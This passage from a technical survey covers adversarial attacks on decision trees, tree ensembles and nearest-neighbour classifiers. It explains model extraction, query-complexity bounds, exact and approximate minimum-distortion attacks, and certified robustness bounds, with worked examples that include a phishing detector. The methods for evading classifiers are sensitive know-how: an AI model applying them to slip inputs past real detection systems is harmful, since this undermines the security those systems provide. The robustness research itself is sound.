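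The guarantee is much weaker when the tree uses many features. For a tree with n thresholds, Khouna and colleagues compare the worst case with 2n + 1 queries, the minimum an attacker would need to confirm a tree they already knew. They also prove that no other method that repeatedly divides the space can guarantee a better ratio between the two. A tree with five thresholds on each of ten features could take 2 · 6¹⁰ − 1 queries, about 121 million, against a minimum of 101.

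In practice the attack did far better than this, copying single trees with orders of magnitude fewer queries than the method of Tramèr and colleagues. For random forests, the number of queries grew more slowly than the number of nodes. But the forest experiments used only COMPAS, a criminal reoffending dataset with five features, three of them binary. Such data has few distinct places to put a threshold, however many trees the forest has, so the result may not hold for forests with dozens of continuous features.

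The service also has to do a lot of computation for the attacker. In the experiments, the nearest counterfactuals were found with the method from *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021), which solves a mixed-integer program using the whole ensemble. If the service measures distance in the attacker's norm, a nearest counterfactual is by definition an adversarial example at the robustness radius. An attacker with only one input to change could therefore submit that input and use the counterfactual the service returns, without copying the model.

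### When a copy is good enough for an exact attack

An attacker who has a functionally equivalent copy of a single tree can find the nearest adversarial example by comparing the input's distances to the leaves, with no further search on the target. Khouna and colleagues' attack copies a forest as one equivalent tree, so the same calculation works if that tree is small enough to store. An attacker who recovered the separate trees of an ensemble could use the exact solvers for ensembles.

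Small errors in the thresholds do little harm. If each threshold is accurate to within 0.001, the attacker can move the input an extra 0.001 past each one, which adds at most 0.001 to the l-infinity distortion. A missing leaf is a bigger problem. In the one-split tree with an extra box, the label flips where x₁ exceeds 3 and also inside a small box whose nearest corner is (1, 1). A copy without the box gives a robustness radius of 3, but the true l2 radius is 1.41. Querying a point just past (3, 0) confirms that the adversarial example works but doesn't reveal that a nearer one exists.

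The copy can establish the radius only if it matches the model everywhere within that distance of the input. Agreement on test data doesn't guarantee this, because the test inputs may never reach a small leaf that could contain an adversarial example.

Copying can take relatively few queries when leaf identifiers are available. The German Credit tree took 1,150, fewer than the 4,229 that OPT used at its earliest stopping point on one HIGGS input, though the HIGGS model had 255 trees. Each further attack can then be worked out on the copy, with one query to the original model to confirm it. Copying compares less well with direct attack when the target is an ensemble that returns only labels, and Tramèr and colleagues observe that extracting a model seems harder in general than evading it.

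### A lower bound for an attack prepared in advance

An attacker may only need to learn roughly where the model is vulnerable, rather than copy it exactly. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) study how many queries even this approximate knowledge requires.

They measure success over the whole distribution of inputs. Let h(X) be the true label of a random input X. The best white-box error at distortion limit ε is

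AR(f, ε) = P[ f(x′) ≠ h(X) for some x′ within ε of X ]

An attacker who has finished querying must produce a perturbation rule p, a function that moves every possible input by at most ε. Its error is

AR(f, p) = P[ f(p(X)) ≠ h(X) ]

The query complexity is the smallest number of queries that lets some attacker reach AR(f, p) ≥ ½ · AR(f, ε) with probability at least 0.99 over the choice of training set. Both errors include inputs that the model already misclassifies, whereas the experiments of Yang and colleagues started only from correctly classified inputs.

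This attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the input distribution, the true labels and the learning algorithm. Only the training set is secret. Głuch and Urbanke based the definition on substitute attacks, in which the attacker queries the target, trains a substitute, and crafts adversarial examples without querying the target again.

Their main tool is a counting argument. With two classes, each query has two possible answers, so q queries have at most 2^q possible sequences of answers, even if each query depends on the answers before it. The attacker can therefore end up with at most 2^q different rules. Suppose that no single rule succeeds against more than a fraction s of the classifiers that the training process could produce. Then 2^q rules succeed against at most 2^q · s of them. An attacker who may fail with probability at most κ needs this to be at least 1 − κ, which gives

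q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s)

If a rule works for only one classifier in 2¹⁰⁰ and κ is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 100 queries. Głuch and Urbanke describe this in terms of entropy. The attacker needs more queries as the decision boundary becomes less predictable to someone who hasn't seen the training set.

### The two-interval task

They apply the argument to 1-NN on a simple task in the plane. Two parallel line segments of length m lie a distance z apart, and each segment is one class. The classifier stores 2m random points from the segments, about one per unit of length. The attacker may move an input by up to z/10.

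A 1-NN model makes mistakes where one segment happens to have a long gap between stored examples. Suppose z = 1 and the only stored examples nearby are (0, 0) and (3, 0) from the lower class and (1.5, 1) from the upper class. Every input on the lower segment between 1.083 and 1.917 is closer to the upper example and gets the wrong label. With a limit of 0.1, an attacker can also change the label of inputs up to about 0.12 beyond either end of that stretch.

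The positions of such gaps depend only on the stored examples nearby, so learning about one gap doesn't help the attacker find another far along the segment. A rule fixed in advance has to work on many nearly independent stretches. The number of stretches grows with m, so the probability that the rule works on all of them shrinks exponentially. Taking the logarithm gives a lower bound proportional to m, and therefore to the size of the training set.

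The theorem is narrower than the general definition suggests. Its standard of success is 1 − λ rather than one half, where λ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on z. In the gap above, one half would be far too easy to reach. An attacker who leaves every input unchanged already gets 78% of the best white-box error, because the definition counts the model's existing mistakes. Moving every input 0.1 straight towards the other segment raises this to 90% without any queries. If λ is small, the bound applies only to attackers who must come very close to the white-box optimum.

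Copying a linear classifier on the same two segments takes far fewer queries. Its boundary is a straight line, so an attacker can approximately locate it with two binary searches, regardless of the training set's size. The bound therefore comes from the local structure of 1-NN, not from the task.

### Why single inputs can still be cheap

Attacking a particular input can still take few queries. Suppose the attacker wants to change the label of (1, 0), which the 1-NN model classifies correctly and which is 0.069 from the boundary. Querying the four points 0.1 to the right, left, above and below is enough, because the model mislabels (1.1, 0). Four queries would still be enough if the segments were a million times longer and the model stored a million times as many examples.

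The lower bound applies to an attacker who must commit to a single rule for all inputs before seeing which inputs will matter, and who can't query the target again. It therefore covers a substitute that has to serve for all inputs after access ends, but not OPT, HopSkipJump or Square Attack, which keep querying while they work on a given input. Głuch and Urbanke mention the number of queries per input as a separate question worth studying.

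They prove the bound only for 1-NN on this synthetic two-dimensional task, and give no such bound for trees. They conjecture that it behaves similarly in higher dimensions, where the number of training examples k-NN needs may grow at least exponentially with the number of features, and the attacker's queries would grow with it. The neural substitute of Papernot and colleagues agreed with a 1-NN model on 82.46% of test digits after about 3,600 queries, although the model stored 50,000 examples. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, because a substitute can get most ordinary digits right without locating the small gaps where the model is vulnerable.

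## Exact and white-box attacks on nearest-neighbour classifiers

An attacker who can read a nearest-neighbour model's stored examples can calculate where its boundary lies without probing for it with queries. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* that the robustness radius of 1-NN can be calculated exactly in polynomial time. The exact calculation soon becomes impractical as k grows, so most attacks use faster methods that don't guarantee finding the exact radius.

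### A quadratic program for each stored example

A 1-NN model changes its label when some stored example of another class is nearer to the input than every stored example of the original class. Take one example b of another class and look for the smallest change δ to the input x that brings this about:

minimise ½‖δ‖² subject to ‖x + δ − b‖ ≤ ‖x + δ − a‖ for every stored example a of the original class

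Solving this problem for every b and keeping the shortest δ gives the robustness radius. The remaining examples of other classes need no constraints, because if the input ends up nearer to one of them, its label still changes.

Squaring both sides makes each constraint linear, because the term ‖x + δ‖² cancels:

δ · (b − a) ≥ (‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / 2

The input has to reach the bisector of a and b, the flat surface of points equally far from both. Minimising a squared length under linear constraints is a convex quadratic program, which can be solved in polynomial time. With n stored examples, there are fewer than n programs with fewer than n constraints each, so the whole calculation also takes polynomial time. Each program finds the nearest point of a cell without listing the cell's corners. Computing the full Voronoi diagram would be impractical, because the time can grow as n to the power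 d/2, and d/2 is 392 for an MNIST image.

Suppose the input is at the origin, the only stored example of its own class is at (0, 1), and the only example of another class is at (3, 0). The constraint is 3δ₁ − δ₂ ≥ 4. Moving straight towards (3, 0) changes the label at a distance of 1.333, but the nearest point that satisfies the constraint is (1.2, −0.4), at a distance of 4/√10, or about 1.265. The path to this point is shorter because it leads away from (0, 1) as well as towards (3, 0).

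Wang and colleagues point out that an earlier paper wrongly placed the minimum on a straight line between the input and a stored example. The resulting error has no upper limit. If the example of the input's own class is at (2.8, 1) instead, the straight path has length 0.4 and the true minimum is 0.078.

### Lower bounds and skipped programs

Every quadratic program has a dual, a second problem whose solutions bound the first from below. Here the dual has one multiplier λ ≥ 0 for each constraint. Writing h for the right-hand side of a constraint, it is

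maximise Σ λh − ½ ‖Σ λ(b − a)‖²

Any set of non-negative multipliers gives a dual value no greater than the smallest ½‖δ‖². In the three-point example, the dual is 4λ − 5λ². Guessing λ = 0.3 gives 0.75, so no adversarial example lies closer than √1.5 ≈ 1.225. The best choice, λ = 0.4, gives 0.8 and the exact distance of 1.265. With several examples of other classes, the attacker needs a bound for each one, and the smallest of these bounds is a lower bound on the robustness radius.

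Using a single nonzero multiplier gives a bound that needs no solver:

min over b of max over a of (‖x − b‖² − ‖x − a‖²) / (2‖b − a‖)

with negative values counted as zero. The fraction is the distance from the input to the bisector of a and b. To get nearer to b than to every a, the input has to reach all of these bisectors, including the farthest. The bound can be too low when several bisectors matter at once. If the three-point example gains another example of the input's own class at (0, −1), the minimum rises to 1.333, at the corner where two bisectors meet, but the bound stays at 1.265.

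The same bound makes most of the quadratic programs unnecessary. Wang and colleagues sort the examples of other classes by distance from the input and solve the quadratic program for the nearest one first, which gives some distortion r. They then skip any later b that has a bisector farther away than r. In the three-point case, a further stored example at (5, 0) has a bisector at distance 2.35, so it can't improve on 1.265. An MNIST digit has about 54,000 stored examples of other classes, and on average only 2.53 of them required a quadratic program, compared with 25.49 without the sorting.

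For the remaining programs, Wang and colleagues use a solver that starts with all multipliers at zero and changes one at a time. The solver is fast because few multipliers end up above zero. In 100 of the MNIST programs, the average was about 50 out of 7,613. The nearest point of such a cell therefore lies on about 50 bisectors, and HopSkipJump's estimate of a single normal is least reliable at corners like this.

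### The two simple baselines

The direct attack moves the input in a straight line towards stored examples of another class until the label changes. Yang and colleagues aim at the centre of the k nearest such examples. For 1-NN, Wang and colleagues aim at a single nearby example, and they also try ten examples and keep the best result. In the three-point example, this attack returns 1.333.

The kernel-substitution attack replaces the model with a smooth approximation in which every stored example votes with a weight that falls with distance, such as exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/σ²). Each class's share of the vote then has a gradient, which the attacker follows across the boundary. With one example per class, the gradient is perpendicular to the bisector, so the attack finds the true minimum of 1.265 in the three-point example. With more examples, the result depends on the width σ. A large σ gives distant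 examples too much influence and shifts the boundary, while a small σ makes the gradient vanish. At σ = 0.5, the other class's share at the origin of the three-point example is only about 10⁻¹⁴.

Wang and colleagues compared these attacks with their own on 100 correctly classified images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The running times are totals for all 100:

| Method | MNIST, average l2 | MNIST, seconds | Fashion-MNIST, average l2 | Fashion-MNIST, seconds |
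|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact minimum | 1.491 | 178 | 1.128 | 131 |
| Lower bound without a solver | 1.370 | 102 | 1.073 | 101 |
| Quadratic program, nearest example only | 1.530 | 44 | 1.142 | 38 |
| Quadratic programs, ten nearest examples | 1.491 | 108 | 1.128 | 66 |
| Straight line to one example | 1.851 | 145 | 1.446 | 116 |
| Straight lines to ten examples | 1.755 | 512 | 1.413 | 504 |
| Straight line to a class average | 4.561 | 41 | 4.179 | 39 |
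| Kernel substitution | 1.616 | 164 | 1.264 | 146 |

The exact method took less than two seconds per image, so there is little reason to use a weaker attack on a 1-NN model of this size. Kernel substitution produced perturbations 8% larger than the minimum on MNIST and 12% larger on Fashion-MNIST. Moving in a straight line towards one example produced perturbations 24% and 28% larger.

The ranking of the baselines depends on the norm. Yang and colleagues tested 1-NN on nine datasets in the l-infinity norm. The direct attack's average distortion was 1.2 to 2.9 times the exact minimum. Kernel substitution did worse, at 1.5 to 6.4 times. Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) say in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* that gradient-based attacks generally do not work well for finding the smallest l-infinity change.

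The exact method carries over easily, with a linear program in place of the quadratic one. Wang and colleagues used it to compare 1-NN with a convolutional network on MNIST, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. The 1-NN model's error rate under attack is known to be exactly 27.06%, because the attack and the proof of robustness gave the same figure. The network's error rate was between 81.68%, which the attack achieved, and 100%, which the verification method could not rule out. Without an attack, the network was more accurate, with an error rate of 1.07% against 3.41%.

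### Why larger k is harder

For k above 1, each set of k stored examples has its own region, and an input is in that region if it is nearer to each of the k than to each of the other n − k. Each region therefore has k(n − k) constraints, and there are up to "n choose k" regions. With 2,000 stored examples, 1-NN has 2,000 regions, 3-NN has up to 1.3 billion with 5,991 constraints each, and 5-NN has up to 265 trillion.

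Many of these regions are empty. Take the earlier 3-NN phishing detector, with phishing examples at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and legitimate ones at 0.6 and 0.7, and add a legitimate example at 0.8. Of the 20 possible sets of three, only four are ever the three nearest neighbours of an input:

| Three nearest examples | Inputs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | below 0.35 | phishing |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.35 to 0.45 | phishing |
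| 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.55 | legitimate |
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | above 0.55 | legitimate |

An input at 0.25 therefore has a robustness radius of 0.20. With hundreds of features, far more sets have their own regions, and the attacker can't tell in advance which ones matter.

A cleverer algorithm is unlikely to remove this difficulty. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) studies the same minimum as a way of explaining a prediction. It confirms that the straight-line version takes time n^O(k), which is polynomial for any fixed k. It also proves that the problem is NP-complete when k is part of the input, and W[1]-hard when k is treated as a parameter. Under widely believed assumptions, W[1]-hardness means that no algorithm runs in time f(k) · n^c, where f is any function of k and c is a constant that doesn't depend on k. The proof reduces finding k mutually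 connected nodes in a graph to a radius question about a (2k − 1)-NN classifier.

### Searching a limited number of regions

Yang and colleagues have an exact attack that searches every region, and it works on trees as well. Their approximate version for k-NN searches only regions that contain a stored example near the input:

1. Find the nearest stored examples with a different label from the input's. For 3-NN, they use 50.
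2. For each one, find its k nearest stored examples, counting itself. These define the region that contains it.
3. Solve a convex program for the point of that region closest to the input.
4. Return the closest point found.

For 1-NN, the attack's average distortion was at most 0.003 above the exact minimum on each of the nine datasets. For larger k, it can miss the minimum however many stored examples it searches from, because a region may contain none of them. In the 3-NN phishing detector, all three legitimate examples lie above 0.55, so the attack searches only that region and returns a distortion of 0.30. It misses the region between 0.45 and 0.55, which can be reached with the minimum distortion of 0.20.

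Yang and colleagues argue that every region searched must have a different label from the input, because each region contains an example with a different label. This holds for 1-NN but can fail for k = 3. For instance, a legitimate example surrounded by phishing ones lies in a region that the model classifies as phishing, so the attacker also has to check each region's label.

GeoAdEx, the attack introduced in *Adversarial Examples for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers Based on Higher-Order Voronoi Diagrams* (2020), searches outward from the input through the cells of a higher-order Voronoi diagram. Each cell contains the points that share the same k nearest stored examples, and neighbouring cells differ in one of those examples. GeoAdEx keeps a queue of cells ordered by distance from the input and repeatedly takes the nearest one. If the label there differs from the input's, the search stops.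 Otherwise, it adds the cell's neighbours to the queue.

In the phishing detector, GeoAdEx starts in the cell for 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The next cell, at distance 0.10, still has the label "phishing". The one after that, at distance 0.20, has the label "legitimate". The search ends there with the exact minimum, because every nearer cell has already come out of the queue with the original label. If the attacker runs out of time before the search ends, the distance reached so far is still a lower bound on the radius.

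The search can skip cells beyond the radius, but in high dimensions a vast number can lie within it. For larger k, GeoAdEx therefore uses shortcuts that lose the guarantee.

### A gradient attack on a smoothed vote

Sitawarin and Wagner avoid regions altogether. They choose a few stored examples as guides and minimise a smooth loss that pulls the input towards guides of another class and pushes it away from guides of its own:

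Σ max { w(‖g − (x + δ)‖² − η²) + Δ, 0 } + c‖δ‖²

The sum runs over the guides g, with w = 1 for another class and w = −1 for the original one. The threshold η is the distance from the current point to its k-th nearest neighbour, so each term is close to zero once its guide is on the desired side of that distance. The small constant Δ prevents ties, and c controls the preference for small changes. The attack proceeds as follows:

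1. Choose k + 1 guides for odd k. Half are the nearest examples of the original class, and half are a close group from one other class.
2. Take gradient steps to reduce the loss, updating η and the guides every 20 steps.
3. Adjust c by binary search, and repeat the attack from the three nearest examples of other classes.
4. Keep the smallest change that alters the real model's label.

The guides from the original class correct the error of the straight-line attack. At the start of the three-point example, the guide at (3, 0) pulls the input to the right and the guide at (0, 1) pushes it down. Together they give the direction (3, −1), which leads straight to the true minimum. An earlier version of the attack used only guides from the other class, so it would move the input toward (3, 0).

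Sitawarin and Wagner compared the attacks on MNIST threes and fives, with 2,000 stored examples and all 784 pixels. The running times are totals for 100 images:

| k | Attack | Average l2 distortion | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yang and colleagues, exact | 2.475 | 30 hours |
| 1 | Yang and colleagues, approximate | 2.475 | 2 hours |
| 1 | Sitawarin and Wagner | 2.748 | 5 minutes |
| 3 | Yang and colleagues, approximate | 2.986 | 11 hours |
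| 3 | Sitawarin and Wagner | 2.967 | 5 minutes |
| 5 | Yang and colleagues, approximate | 3.247 | 44 hours |
| 5 | Sitawarin and Wagner | 3.091 | 5 minutes |

The gradient attack overshot the minimum by 11% for k = 1. For k = 3 and k = 5, it beat the region search by only 0.6% and 5%, and nobody knows how far above the minimum either attack was. The region search should fall further behind for larger k, because 50 regions are a smaller share of the total as k grows.

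The 30 hours for k = 1 reflect the software more than the difficulty of the problem. Wang and colleagues computed exact minima for 100 MNIST images in three minutes, with roughly 30 times as many stored examples. The hardware differed, but most of the speedup probably came from skipping optimisation programs and from the specialised solver. Sitawarin and Wagner did not include Wang and colleagues' method in their comparison.

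The gradient attack is also much stronger than its earlier version. On a 5-NN model of all ten digits, the earlier version needed an average distortion of 3.32 and failed on 3% of the images, while the improved version succeeded on every image with an average distortion of 2.19.

### Certified bounds for larger k

Wang and colleagues also extended their lower bound to larger k. For two classes and k = 3, an attacker needs two of the three nearest examples to be from the other class, so one can still be from the original class. For each example of the other class, the attacker can therefore ignore the farthest bisector but must move at least the distance to the second farthest. The attacker must do this for two such examples, so the second smallest of these distances is a lower bound on the radius.

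In the phishing detector, the input is at 0.25, and the second-farthest bisectors are at distances 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 from it. The second smallest of these distances, 0.20, is exactly the robustness radius. For general odd k, the calculation uses the ((k + 1)/2)-th farthest bisectors and the ((k + 1)/2)-th smallest of their distances, and it takes no longer as k grows.

To get an upper bound, Wang and colleagues choose a group of (k + 1)/2 examples of the other class and solve a quadratic program that brings the input nearer to them than to any example of the original class. They then drop the constraints from (k − 1)/2 examples of the original class that are holding the solution back, and solve the program again. On MNIST zeros and eights, the average bounds were:

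| k | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.268 | 2.494 |
| 3 | 2.230 | 3.089 |
| 5 | 2.201 | 3.417 |
| 7 | 2.193 | 3.636 |
| 9 | 2.183 | 3.786 |

Wang and colleagues describe both bounds as tight, which is fair for k = 1, but at k = 9 the upper bound is 73% above the lower one. The fact that the upper bound rises with k is therefore weak evidence that a larger k makes the model more robust.

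### When the classifier uses another distance

These methods rely on the classifier finding neighbours by straight-line distance, which makes every bisector flat. With other norms, Voronoi cells are not necessarily convex, as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2019) note in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints*. Wang and colleagues could still use linear programs for l-infinity distortion because they used that norm only to measure the perturbation and kept straight-line distance in the classifier.

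Barceló and colleagues prove that if the classifier also measures distance in the l1 norm, deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance is NP-complete. The same is true for binary features when the distance is the number of features that differ. Using general-purpose solvers, Barceló and colleagues still computed explanations in under two minutes for 1-NN models with hundreds of features and thousands of stored examples, even for the NP-hard problems. In one case, with MNIST digits reduced to black and white, the nearest input to a 4 that the model classified as a 9 differed from it in 13 of 784 pixels.

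## Exact and white-box attacks on trees and tree ensembles

An attacker who can read a single decision tree can find the nearest adversarial example by checking each leaf once. An ensemble is much harder to attack because each of its regions combines one leaf from every tree. The number of regions can therefore grow exponentially with the number of trees, much as it does for k-NN as k increases. Exact attacks on ensembles can take minutes or hours per input, so researchers have developed faster white-box attacks that usually come close to the minimum distance.

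### One tree

The attacker measures the distance from the input to the box of every leaf with another label and keeps the smallest. The box of a leaf at depth D has at most D sides, so a tree with L leaves takes about L · D comparisons.

Papernot and colleagues used a cruder method in their transfer experiments. It starts at the input's leaf, moves up to the parent node, and searches the parent's other subtree for a leaf of another class. If it finds none, it moves up another level and searches again. Once it finds one, it changes whichever features the path to that leaf requires.

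This method never measures distance, so it can choose a leaf that is close in the tree but far in the input space. Suppose the root sends inputs with x₁ above 0.5 to a "legitimate" leaf, and the remaining inputs are "phishing" if x₂ is at most 0.9 and "legitimate" otherwise. From (0.45, 0.1), the method tries the split on x₂ first and raises x₂ by just over 0.8, although raising x₁ by just over 0.05 would have been enough. On nine datasets, Yang and colleagues found that the method's average l-infinity distortion was between 1.15 and 5 times the exact minimum.

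### Why ensembles are hard

An ensemble of T trees with L leaves each has up to L^T leaf combinations, or about 10⁷²² for 300 trees of 256 leaves. Many combinations are empty because their leaves' boxes don't overlap. For example, the small phishing GBDT has leaves A, B and C in its first tree, and D (x₂ ≤ 0.6) and E (x₂ > 0.6) in its second. Of the six combinations, B with E is impossible because B requires x₂ ≤ 0.3. Yang and colleagues found that most combinations are also empty in forests trained on real data, but an attacker still needs a way to avoid checking every combination.

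Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that no efficient attack method works for every tree ensemble unless P = NP. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list. A typical clause is "a is true, or b is false, or c is true".

A 3-SAT problem with m clauses becomes an ensemble with one feature per variable and one tree per clause. A variable counts as true when its feature is above 0.5. Each tree returns +1 when its clause holds and −m when it fails, so an input that satisfies every clause scores m. If any clause fails, the total is at most −m + (m − 1) = −1. The ensemble therefore gives some input a positive score exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

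Even deciding whether a tree ensemble ever returns the other label, at any distance, is NP-complete. This is a worst-case result, and the problem may be easier for ensembles trained on real data. Boosted stumps are an exception for l-infinity attacks, because an attacker with a fixed limit on the change to each feature can choose the most damaging value of each one separately.

### The mixed-integer program

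Kantchelian and colleagues find the exact minimum by writing the attack as a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. They then solve it with a general-purpose solver.

The program has a variable p for each distinct split, equal to 1 if the new input goes left and 0 if it goes right. For the small GBDT, p₁ stands for x₁ ≤ 0.5, p₂ for x₂ ≤ 0.3 and p₃ for x₂ ≤ 0.6. Each leaf also has a variable, which is 1 if the input reaches the leaf and 0 otherwise. Using the leaf's letter for its variable, the constraints are:

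| Purpose | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Keep the two splits on x₂ consistent | p₂ ≤ p₃ |
| Select one leaf per tree | A + B + C = 1 and D + E = 1 |
| Follow the first tree's root | A = p₁ |
| Follow the first tree's lower split | B ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − C |
| Follow the second tree's split | D = p₃ |
| Change the label to "legitimate" | −A − 0.2B + 0.5C − 0.3D + 0.8E > 0 |

From the input (0.4, 0.1), the l1 distortion is

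0.1(1 − p₁) + 0.2(1 − p₂) + 0.3(1 − p₃)

The last two terms belong to x₂. Moving x₂ past 0.3 adds 0.2 to the distortion, and moving it past 0.6 adds another 0.3. The solver finds p₁ = 0, p₂ = 0 and p₃ = 1, which selects leaves C and D for a score of +0.2 and a distortion of 0.3.

For the l2 norm, only the weights in the objective change. Passing the split on x₁ adds 0.01 to the squared distance, passing the first split on x₂ adds 0.04, and passing the second adds a further 0.21, so the objective is still linear. For the l-infinity norm, the program minimises a new variable b, which is constrained to be at least as large as the change to each feature.

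Only the split variables have to be whole numbers. Once they are fixed, the constraints force each leaf variable to be 0 or 1, so the solver doesn't have to branch on the leaf variables. The program's size grows in proportion to the model's, but the solving time can grow much faster.

Kantchelian and colleagues tested the program on images of the digits 2 and 6. They compared 1,000 boosted trees of depth 4 and a forest of 80 trees with five other models, using 100 images that all seven classified correctly. The two ensembles were the easiest to fool in every norm. The comparison with the linear models and a classifier made of several linear pieces is reliable because the researchers computed exact minima. They used only heuristic attacks on the neural network and the kernel support vector machine, so the results may overstate how robust those two models are.

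### Changing one feature at a time

Because the exact program can be slow, Kantchelian and colleagues also built a fast approximate attack for the l0 norm, which counts how many features change. At each step, it finds the feature whose change moves the score furthest towards the other label.

Symbolic prediction finds the best change to a single feature without running a full prediction for every useful value of every feature, which would take too long on a large model. It goes down each tree once, recording what each leaf would require of the input and how the score would change. It abandons a branch as soon as reaching it would mean changing two features. It then adds up the score changes across all trees and picks the best change.

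From (0.4, 0.1), raising x₁ past 0.5 in the first tree adds 0.8 to the score. The attack excludes leaf C because reaching it requires two changes. In the second tree, raising x₂ past 0.6 adds 1.1. The attack raises x₂ first, bringing the score to −0.2, and then raises x₁, which changes the label. The label cannot be changed here with fewer than two features, but the l1 distortion is 0.6, twice the minimum, because the attack does not account for how far each feature moves.

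This attack was fast enough to be useful for training. Kantchelian and colleagues generated more than 11 million adversarial examples while boosting a new model with 1,000 trees of depth 6, and the new model was about as accurate as the original. On one input, the exact solver was still running after a day, so they reported the best example it had found within an hour.

The hardened model's l0 distortions were larger than the original model's, but they are only upper bounds on the minimum distortion, so they don't prove that it was more robust. Its l1, l2 and l-infinity distortions were smaller than the original model's exact minima, so on average it was easier to attack in those norms.

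### Searching regions that contain training examples

Yang and colleagues describe exhaustive search in a way that covers both trees and nearest-neighbour models. They call a classifier (s, m)-decomposable if the input space divides into s convex regions, each defined by at most m linear constraints and assigned a single label.

They prove that their exact region-based attack, which searches all of these regions, returns an adversarial example at the robustness radius in the l1, l2 and l-infinity norms, and that its running time is s times a polynomial in m and the number of features. A single tree has s = L and m = D, so the attack is fast. An ensemble has s = L^T and m = DT, so the attack is still exact but too slow to be practical.

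For forests, they therefore use the same shortcut as for k-NN and search only the regions that contain nearby training examples, up to 100 of them. Running a training example through the trees gives its leaf tuple, so the attack never searches an empty combination of leaves. It can still miss the nearest region, as it can for k-NN. If the only "legitimate" example available for the small GBDT is (0.9, 0.9), the attack searches the region of C and E and returns an l-infinity distortion of 0.5. It misses the region of C and D, at distance 0.2, because that region contains no example.

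### The leaf-tuple attack

LT-Attack, the method of Zhang and colleagues, also starts from an input with the wrong label but then moves from region to region. It describes its position by a leaf tuple and calls a tuple valid if the boxes of its leaves overlap. Each step works as follows:

1. List the valid tuples that differ from the current one in a single tree's leaf.
2. Keep those with the wrong label.
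3. Move to the one whose box comes closest to the original input.
4. Stop if none is closer than the current box.

Suppose the attack on (0.4, 0.1) starts at (0.9, 0.9), where the tuple is (C, E). The nearest point of that region is (0.5, 0.6), at an l1 distance of 0.6. The neighbouring tuples are:

| New tuple | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (A, E) | −0.2 | Original label |
| (B, E) | none | Boxes don't overlap |
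| (C, D) | +0.2 | Wrong label, at distance 0.3 |

The attack moves to (C, D), whose nearest point is (0.5, 0.3). From there, (A, D) and (B, D) both have the original label, so it stops at the exact minimum.

The second step didn't need to check the second tree. At (0.5, 0.3), two edges stop the point from moving closer to the input, and both belong to leaf C of the first tree. Leaf D's edge is at x₂ = 0.6, so replacing D would leave both of C's edges in place. In general, the point can get closer only if some feature moves towards its original value. If another tree's edge blocks that feature, changing a tree that doesn't touch the point cannot help. Zhang and colleagues prove that checking the trees that touch the point is enough to find every closer neighbour.

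On the 300-tree HIGGS model, the attack looked at an average of 24 neighbours per step and took 107 steps, so it checked only about 2,600 tuples per starting point, out of up to 10⁷²² combinations. To find the valid neighbours, the program computes the overlap of all the other trees' boxes and follows only the branches of the changing tree that intersect this overlap.

A step of LT-Attack can cover any distance in the input space. In the earlier single tree with two misclassified regions, hard-label attacks stalled at (3, 0) because they couldn't cross the gap to the nearer corner at (−1, 2). LT-Attack can replace one leaf with the other in a single step. With one tree, every other leaf is a neighbour, so the attack always finds the exact minimum.

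Real models often have several trees that split a feature at the same value, especially when the features are whole-number pixel intensities. Crossing that value changes all those trees at once, so the program allows this as a single step. By default, it runs from 20 random starting points. When a run stops, the program makes up to 300 small random changes to the result and continues if one improves it.

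### What the stopping point guarantees

When LT-Attack stops, no valid tuple that differs from the current one in a single leaf is both closer to the original input and misclassified. Zhang and colleagues prove the slightly stronger result that no valid combination of the leaves found in closer neighbouring tuples gives a better adversarial example, even if it changes the leaves of many trees at once.

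This is because the trees' scores are added together. Suppose the current score is +0.5 and a positive score means the input is misclassified. Two changes would each bring the input closer to the original, but one lowers the score by 0.6 and the other by 0.7, so either one restores the original label. Making both changes gives a score of −0.8, which also restores it.

The guarantee doesn't cover leaves that appear only in invalid or more distant neighbours. Consider two trees that use a single feature x:

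| Range of x | First tree | Second tree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Above 1, up to 2 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Above 2, up to 3 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Above 3 | +2 | −1 | +1 |

The original input is at x = 0, and a positive total gives the wrong label. An attack that starts above 3 moves in to x = 3 and stops. Changing only the first tree's leaf leads to the range from 2 to 3, which has the original label. Changing only the second tree's leaf gives a pair of leaves that no input reaches. The nearest adversarial example is just above 1, and reaching it requires changing both leaves at once. Another random start could land between 1 and 2 and avoid the problem, which is one reason to use several starts.

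Zhang and colleagues also tested a broader search that would escape this trap. It moves the point into any other leaf of any tree and lets the point's leaves in the remaining trees change as needed. On MNIST, it reduced the average l2 distortion by 25% but took about 23 times as long.

### Veritas

LT-Attack gives only an upper bound on the robustness radius. Veritas, the method in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020), gives both upper and lower bounds. Its central problem is to find how far the ensemble's score can move towards the other label when the input moves no more than a given distance.

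It builds on the graph that Chen and colleagues used for verification, in which each leaf is a node and two leaves from different trees are linked if their boxes overlap. If every pair of boxes in a group overlaps, the whole group has a common overlap. Each non-empty region therefore corresponds to a set of leaves, one from each tree, that are all linked to each other. Chen and colleagues find these sets by merging trees in small groups, which soon becomes slow because each merge can produce many more boxes.

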